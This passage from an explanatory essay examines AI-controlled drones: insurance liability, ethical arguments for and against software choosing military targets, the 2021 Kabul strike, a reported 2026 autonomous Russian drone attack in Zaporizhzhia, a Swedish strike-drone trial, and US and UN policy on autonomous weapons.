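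AI controllers make several of these problems worse. Insurers can normally rely on most customers not having accidents on the same day, but one bad update could bring down a thousand drones at once. A policy might treat this as a thousand accidents or as one, with a single payment limit for all the victims. Insurers also need flight and accident data to set a fair price for insuring a new controller.

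If a hostile state takes over a drone and crashes it into a house, the owner may still be liable under section 76 but have no insurance for the damage, because policies often exclude acts of war. To cover such damage, the government would have to require insurance against these attacks or pay the victims itself.

After paying the cyclist, an insurer will often try to recover the money from whoever caused the accident. Under the European Union's directive, it can take over his claim against the manufacturer, including the presumptions that make the claim easier to prove. Leloudas and Bulut argue that the owner's insurer can't rely on strict product liability in the same way in the UK. A badly designed AI controller may therefore raise insurance costs for the manufacturer in the EU, but mainly for the companies that fly the drones in the UK.

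## Replacing the person who decides on a strike

Unlike delivery drones, which kill people only by accident, armed drones are designed to kill, so someone has to decide whether the person or vehicle on camera is a legitimate target and whether to attack. A Reaper's operator may make that decision from another continent, so people were already arguing about the ethics of killing from a distance before software could choose a target. An AI controller takes the decision away from someone who is already away from the battlefield, and some of the older arguments no longer apply.

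### The duty to protect pilots

The philosopher Bradley Strawser (2010), in *Moral Predators*, argued that armies have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft. He compared them to bomb disposal robots. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a soldier can, an officer who sends the soldier anyway risks a life for nothing. Applied to aircraft, the argument is:

1. It is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk that does nothing to achieve a good aim.
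2. An enemy who shoots down a crewed aircraft may kill its pilot, but an enemy who shoots down a drone doesn't harm the remote pilot.
3. So if an attack is justified, and a drone can carry it out about as well as a crewed aircraft, the army should use the drone.

The conclusion depends on both conditions in the third step. Using a drone doesn't make an unjust attack acceptable, and a drone whose crew sees less and kills more bystanders isn't as good as the crewed aircraft.

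This argument barely supports replacing the remote pilot with software. The pilot of a Reaper is already safe from enemy fire, so an AI controller would save no lives on the pilot's side. Pilots of short-range drones are a partial exception, because they often work near the front, where the enemy can attack them.

A drone crew is distant from the people it kills only in a physical sense. A Reaper crew can watch a man for days, see him with his children and then look at his body after the strike, whereas a bomber crew may never see the people it kills. This weakens a common objection to remote killing, which is that distance makes it too easy. In a 2010 report, Philip Alston, then the United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, warned that crews who fight through screens might develop a "PlayStation mentality".

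Leaders may also be quicker to start a war if distance keeps their pilots safe. Body armour has a similar effect on a smaller scale, and few people think soldiers should do without it. The worry is still reasonable, and it is stronger when software replaces the crews, because an army can then add drones without training more pilots.

### Distress among drone crews

If killing by drone felt like a game, it would probably leave crews largely untroubled. *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) found that 4.3% of the 1,084 crew members surveyed, or about 47 people, reported symptoms that matched the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. The paper cites a higher rate, 10% to 18%, for troops returning from deployment.

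In *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in the United States Air Force*, Otto and Webber (2013) used medical records to compare 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft between 2003 and 2011. About 8% of the drone pilots had a recorded mental health problem. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and earlier deployments, the rates in the two groups did not differ significantly.

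The rates aren't comparable, because the survey covered one disorder and the records covered many kinds of problem, including trouble at work or at home. Both methods may also miss people, since a pilot who admits to a mental health problem can lose permission to fly. Drone crews also work long, rotating shifts, which can cause distress even in someone who never fires a missile.

The studies are evidence against the idea that crews feel nothing. They don't measure how readily crews fire, so they can't settle whether distance makes killing easier.

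An AI controller would have the benefit of sparing crews this distress. But someone who would be haunted by killing a child also has a reason to look at the picture again before firing, so removing the distress could reduce that care.

### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US intelligence had warned of another attack involving a white Corolla.

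The strike team had followed the car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He gave colleagues lifts and loaded containers of water, which the team took for explosives. The missile hit the car after he reached his family's home.

The top US general at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published an investigation that identified Ahmadi. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss at the time. He recommended that a separate team challenge the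 strike team's conclusions. In December the Pentagon decided not to discipline anyone.

The strike was a mistake, even though the team had hours to think and nobody in it was under fire. They already believed that Ahmadi was a bomber, so each of his ordinary errands looked suspicious.

An AI controller given the same intelligence could easily have made the same mistake, because water containers look much like containers of explosives from several kilometres up. Software might have been better at noticing the child, because it can check every picture for people without getting tired or distracted. But the army could have had this benefit by giving the crew a program that raised an alarm whenever a child appeared, without letting the program decide on the strike.

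### Arkin's case for replacement

The roboticist Ronald Arkin (2010), in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argued that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He gave several reasons:

- **No fear.** A soldier who expects to be shot may fire first and find out later who was there. A machine can wait, even if waiting means losing the machine.
- **No anger.** Arkin cited a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about 10% reported mistreating non-combatants.
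- **Fewer errors of expectation.** People under stress can ignore facts that don't fit what they expect. Arkin mentioned the *USS Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board.
- **More information.** A machine can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can.

Removing fear and anger matters most when software replaces a soldier on the ground. A remote pilot is already out of danger and can wait before firing, risking only the drone. Replacing the pilot therefore brings less of the benefit Arkin described, although a remote pilot may still be angry, or afraid for troops on the ground.

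The argument about expectations fits the Kabul strike well. But software can have a similar fault. For example, the filter in the MonoRace drone could reject correct camera sightings. Engineers can at least test for this before a flight and change the software on every drone at once, which is harder to do with people.

Arkin proposed a separate component, called an ethical governor, that would check each attack the machine proposed and block any that broke a stored rule. It resembles the simple monitors used in runtime assurance and has the same weakness. If the recognition software had classified Ahmadi's car as a car bomb, a governor that relied on this classification would have approved the strike.

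Jamming gives armies a more practical reason to want such machines. Last-stage guidance helps only after a person has found the target, so an army that wants to attack targets nobody has seen yet, behind heavy jamming, needs software that can choose them.

### Objections to machine decisions

Noel Sharkey (2012), a computer scientist, argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* that machines can't apply the central rules of the laws of war. One is distinction, the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Sharkey pointed out that the law defines a civilian mainly as someone who isn't a combatant, which gives a programmer little help in telling a machine how to recognize one. A man with a rifle, for example, may be a fighter, a shepherd or a wedding guest. Another rule is proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared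 with the military advantage. There is no common unit for measuring the deaths of a family against the value of destroying a radar, so people have to judge whether the harm is excessive.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who also defended remotely piloted drones, argued that moral judgement can't be reduced to a list of rules, so a machine can't reproduce it. They added that even a machine that always made the right decision would not make it for the right reasons. If a soldier killed only legitimate targets, but did it because he hated their ethnic group, many people would think something was wrong with sending him.

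The comparison isn't perfect, because the machine, like a missile, has no reasons of its own rather than bad ones. A defender of AI controllers could say that only the commander's reasons count. That argument is stronger when the commander chose the target than when the commander only described a type of target and the software found an example.

Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified. He compared the decision to kill with a trial, where a correct verdict isn't enough if nobody heard the case. On this view, letting software decide offends human dignity because it treats someone's death as the output of a sorting process.

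Amanda Sharkey was more cautious in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019). She accepted that autonomous weapons can violate dignity but noted that other weapons do too, and advised campaigners not to rely on this argument alone. Artillery kills people the gunner never sees. The dignity objection is therefore strongest when software replaces someone who would have looked at the target, such as a Reaper crew member.

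Human Rights Watch (2012) warned in *Losing Humanity* that replacing soldiers with AI could make it easier for a ruler to massacre protesters. Soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot, but an AI controller has no conscience that could make it disobey.

### A controller that makes half as many mistakes

Suppose that human crews kill 40 civilians by mistake in every 1,000 strikes, and that an AI controller attacking the same kinds of target kills 20. This comparison can help show which of these objections would still hold if the technology improved.

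| Objection | Could better technology remove it? |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of context | Yes, if the controller performs well wherever the army uses it |
| No moral reasons | No, unless engineers build a machine that can understand and act on such reasons |
| Affront to dignity | No, if the wrong lies in killing someone whose case no person has considered |
| Nobody to refuse an order | Only partly, because whoever gives the orders may also control the software |

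The objection about context is much weaker here, though an average can hide a dangerous pattern. If all 20 victims were shepherds whose sticks looked like rifles, the controller would be more dangerous than the crews for shepherds and safer for everyone else. Engineers could probably correct this with more training data, once someone noticed it.

A controller that makes fewer mistakes still doesn't act for moral reasons, and nobody considers the people it kills. But a government that rejects the controller on these grounds accepts 20 more civilian deaths per 1,000 strikes. It would be hard to justify those deaths to the families by saying that a person had considered the victims first. Purves and colleagues concluded only that a machine's decision is deficient in one respect, so other considerations can outweigh that deficiency. Saving 20 lives seems enough in this example, though saving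 only one might not be.

The possible responsibility gap adds to the objections. But a family at Kabul could have identified the people involved and still seen nobody disciplined.

The ability to refuse is different because it can affect the number of deaths. Suppose that two of the 1,000 orders are for unlawful attacks, each of which would kill 30 civilians, and that human crews refuse half of such orders:

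deaths with crews = 40 + (1 × 30) = 70

deaths with the controller = 20 + (2 × 30) = 80

The controller is now worse, although it makes half as many mistakes. With only one unlawful order, the expected totals would be 55 for the person and 50 for the controller, so the controller would be better. Nobody knows the real refusal rate, and many soldiers have obeyed unlawful orders. The example still shows that whether the controller is better depends on the government using it. A state with independent courts and a free press has less need of soldiers who refuse than a dictatorship does, but both can buy the same software.

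A stored rule could make the controller refuse some unlawful attacks, for instance on hospitals. This would help against a rogue officer who can't change the software, but not against a government that can order its engineers to delete the rule.

As with deliveries, greater use could cancel out the reduction in mistaken civilian deaths. The controller would kill as many civilians by mistake in 2,000 strikes as the crews did in 1,000.

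Crews could also use some of the same technology. If a crew with a good alarm for children and other bystanders killed 15 civilians per 1,000 strikes, replacing it with the controller would kill more civilians. But the alarm might encourage automation bias. An army would have to test assisted crews against both the controller and unassisted crews.

Proving that the controller halves mistakes would be difficult. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon did not accept who Ahmadi was until journalists had visited the house and talked to his family and colleagues. Where no reporter can go, the army may count dead civilians as fighters, and a controller's mistakes could look rare because nobody checked.

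### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded near people sheltering beside a building and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that, according to Ukrainian investigators, onboard software had chosen the drone's final target.

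The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia makes in large numbers. According to the investigators' account in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a person programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station. When it gets close, the software looks for a type of object it has been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steers the drone towards it. The investigators had several kinds of evidence for this.

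| What investigators reported | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no control antennas, and the group of about six sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering by radio | The drone could have followed a preset route or had a cable |
| Drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers | They could run image recognition on board | The hardware doesn't reveal which program was running |
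| An unencrypted module held pictures of the terrain | The drone could navigate by comparing them with its camera view | Navigation doesn't require choosing a target |
| The module's code listed types of object to attack | The drone could choose an object by itself | The list doesn't identify the object it chose on that flight |

DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that a missing antenna alone proves little, since an old-fashioned autopilot can fly to fixed coordinates without one. A fibre-optic drone doesn't need a radio antenna either, and Zaporizhzhia is only about 14 km from the front, within reach of a cable. Investigators could check for a cable reel in the wreckage. The terrain pictures make a cable less likely, because a person steering by camera wouldn't need them.

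The readable code is the best evidence, but accounts differ on where the module came from. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, investigators recovered modules both from this attack and from intact test drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the minicomputers were found in the wreckage of other Russian drones. The reporters photographed the modules in two largely intact drones, and Nvidia confirmed their identity from pictures. However, Meduza notes that the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

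There is therefore good evidence that Russia was attacking the city with drones that could choose their own final targets, and this drone was probably one of them. The claim that it was aiming at a propane tank when it crashed is an inference from the code and the location. A flight log from the drone would be much stronger evidence.

All the investigators were Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. But three days before the attack, the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov had already reported that such a drone, a Molniya with only a camera and a computer, had hit a Ukrainian facility, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He had previously seen this arrangement only on another Russian drone, the V2U. He also warned that a drone detector would no longer protect people, since many detectors pick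 up radio signals.

Claims about autonomous weapons need checking. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that Western experts questioned how automated Russia's Lancet-3 drone was. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, found no confirmation that the Russian company Kronshtadt had deployed the drone swarms it had promoted since 2021. She was more convinced by the evidence on the V2U drone, which included its missing communication parts, capable onboard computer and behaviour in battle. In April 2026 she concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

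Bondar told the Times that Zaporizhzhia was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but casualties can include the injured. Her claim is also limited to Russian drones and civilian deaths. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that, in a test two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. *Line Crossed?* adds that Ukraine's own rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. But the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea.

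### What the software decided

Human operators sent the Zaporizhzhia drone to a petrol station in a city, though people often describe the drone as fully autonomous. An attack there endangers civilians whichever tank or pump the drone selects. If the station wasn't a legitimate military target, the main wrong was the human decision to attack it, which a remote pilot with the same orders would also have carried out.

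The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way in and hit a wall before it reached any tank. This was a flying error, so the software may not have killed these people by choosing badly. A skilled pilot with a good picture might have avoided the building. A pilot might also have seen the people and then either turned away or continued.

This attack can't show whether the software is more dangerous to civilians than a pilot would be. According to DroneXL, the acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, told CNN that Russian drones had hit petrol stations in the city 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, a period that includes 6 July, and killed four people. A comparison would require knowing how many of the 54 drones had pilots.

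The software clearly made the attack harder to stop. No operator could call the drone back after launch, and defenders had no radio signals to jam. The city now relies on physical defences. It has put up about 240 miles (390 km) of netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. The sheets might protect a tank, but nobody can be sure what a drone would attack instead.

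The parts are also easy to get. A Jetson Orin starts at $249 and falls outside the US export controls that cover large AI chips. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that buyers can find it on resale markets.

### The Swedish trial

A trial in Sweden used much the same technology with more human control. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes the test, in which the Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the software and BAE Systems Bofors the drone:

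1. People set the limits of the mission, and someone pressed a button to start it.
2. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, found several possible targets and calculated their positions.
3. The software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest.
4. The drone flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds.

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes the drone as relying on a human-drawn map. A map can limit where the software looks, but the software still has to decide what is there. A pilot stood by throughout and could take over.

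Such a limit protects civilians only if there are none inside it. The organisers of a test can keep civilians off the range, but Russia's operators chose a petrol station in a city for their drone. Drawing the boundary gives a human real control, and how well it protects people depends on who draws it and what they know about the area. The boundary also becomes less reliable with time, since a bus can drive into an empty area five minutes after launch.

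Recognition errors can affect where a weapon lands as well as what it attacks. In a separate demonstration in February, Scaleout described estimating distance with one camera from an object's known size:

distance = focal length × real width / width in the picture

If a drone's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vehicle 3 metres wide that spans 30 pixels in the image is 100 metres away. If the object is instead a car 1.8 metres wide, it is 60 metres away. Software that mistakes the car for the larger vehicle will place it 40 metres too far away, unless it corrects the estimate as the drone gets closer.

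Although the software picked the target, the Swedish mission was a supervised flight because a pilot was on standby. That pilot had only one drone to watch and about two minutes between the end of the search and the end of the mission. In a war, the same pilot might have 20 drones to watch, or might be unable to intervene because the link was jammed. The drone would then carry on, since it needed no communication to finish its mission. NATO provided €100,000 in development funding, as well as training and access to test sites, but no army had yet ordered the system.

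### US policy on autonomy in weapons

The main American policy is the January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if a person can override it. The Swedish drone would therefore qualify, despite its standby pilot. A drone with last-stage guidance would normally count as semi-autonomous, because a person selects the target.

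The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department doesn't fix one level for all weapons. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A person can exercise that judgement by choosing the type of target, the area and the duration of the attack, and then activating the weapon.

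Under the directive, a weapon should complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or get further instructions. Developers must test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to deceive it. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. Some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the approval requirement in cases of urgent military need.

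Much depends on how officials interpret "appropriate". A commander who sends a drone to search an empty stretch of sea for warships may exercise enough judgement before launch, but one who sends it to search a city for armed men leaves the software to decide who counts as armed and whether a child is too close. The directive allows officials to treat these cases differently, but it doesn't ensure that they judge the city case correctly. It is also an internal policy, so it binds only the department, which can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

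### The Geneva decision

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the ordinary laws of war apply to them. Countries have discussed the subject for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Tom's Hardware reports that, before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a UN expert group concluded that complying with the laws of war requires human judgement and control.

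The conference gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an international instrument. The group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have. It could become a binding protocol or remain a set of voluntary principles. The Turkish news channel A News reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted countries to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

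The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had called for negotiations. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block what most want.

The Red Cross wants countries to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. If investigators are right about the code used at Zaporizhzhia, the software targeted propane tanks, not people, so the ban on targeting people wouldn't cover it. The ban on unpredictable weapons might, depending on the definition of "unpredictable". Limits on where armies may use autonomous weapons would be more useful, because they could keep such weapons out of cities even when the intended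 target was an object. The laws of war already prohibit attacks on civilians and civilian property, and Russia's conduct suggests that another prohibition might not have stopped it.

Compliance would also be hard to check, because a drone that lets a person choose the target can have the same frame, camera and minicomputer as one that chooses for itself, and a software update could turn one into the other. The Ukrainian investigators could read the Molniya's list of targets only because nobody had encrypted it.
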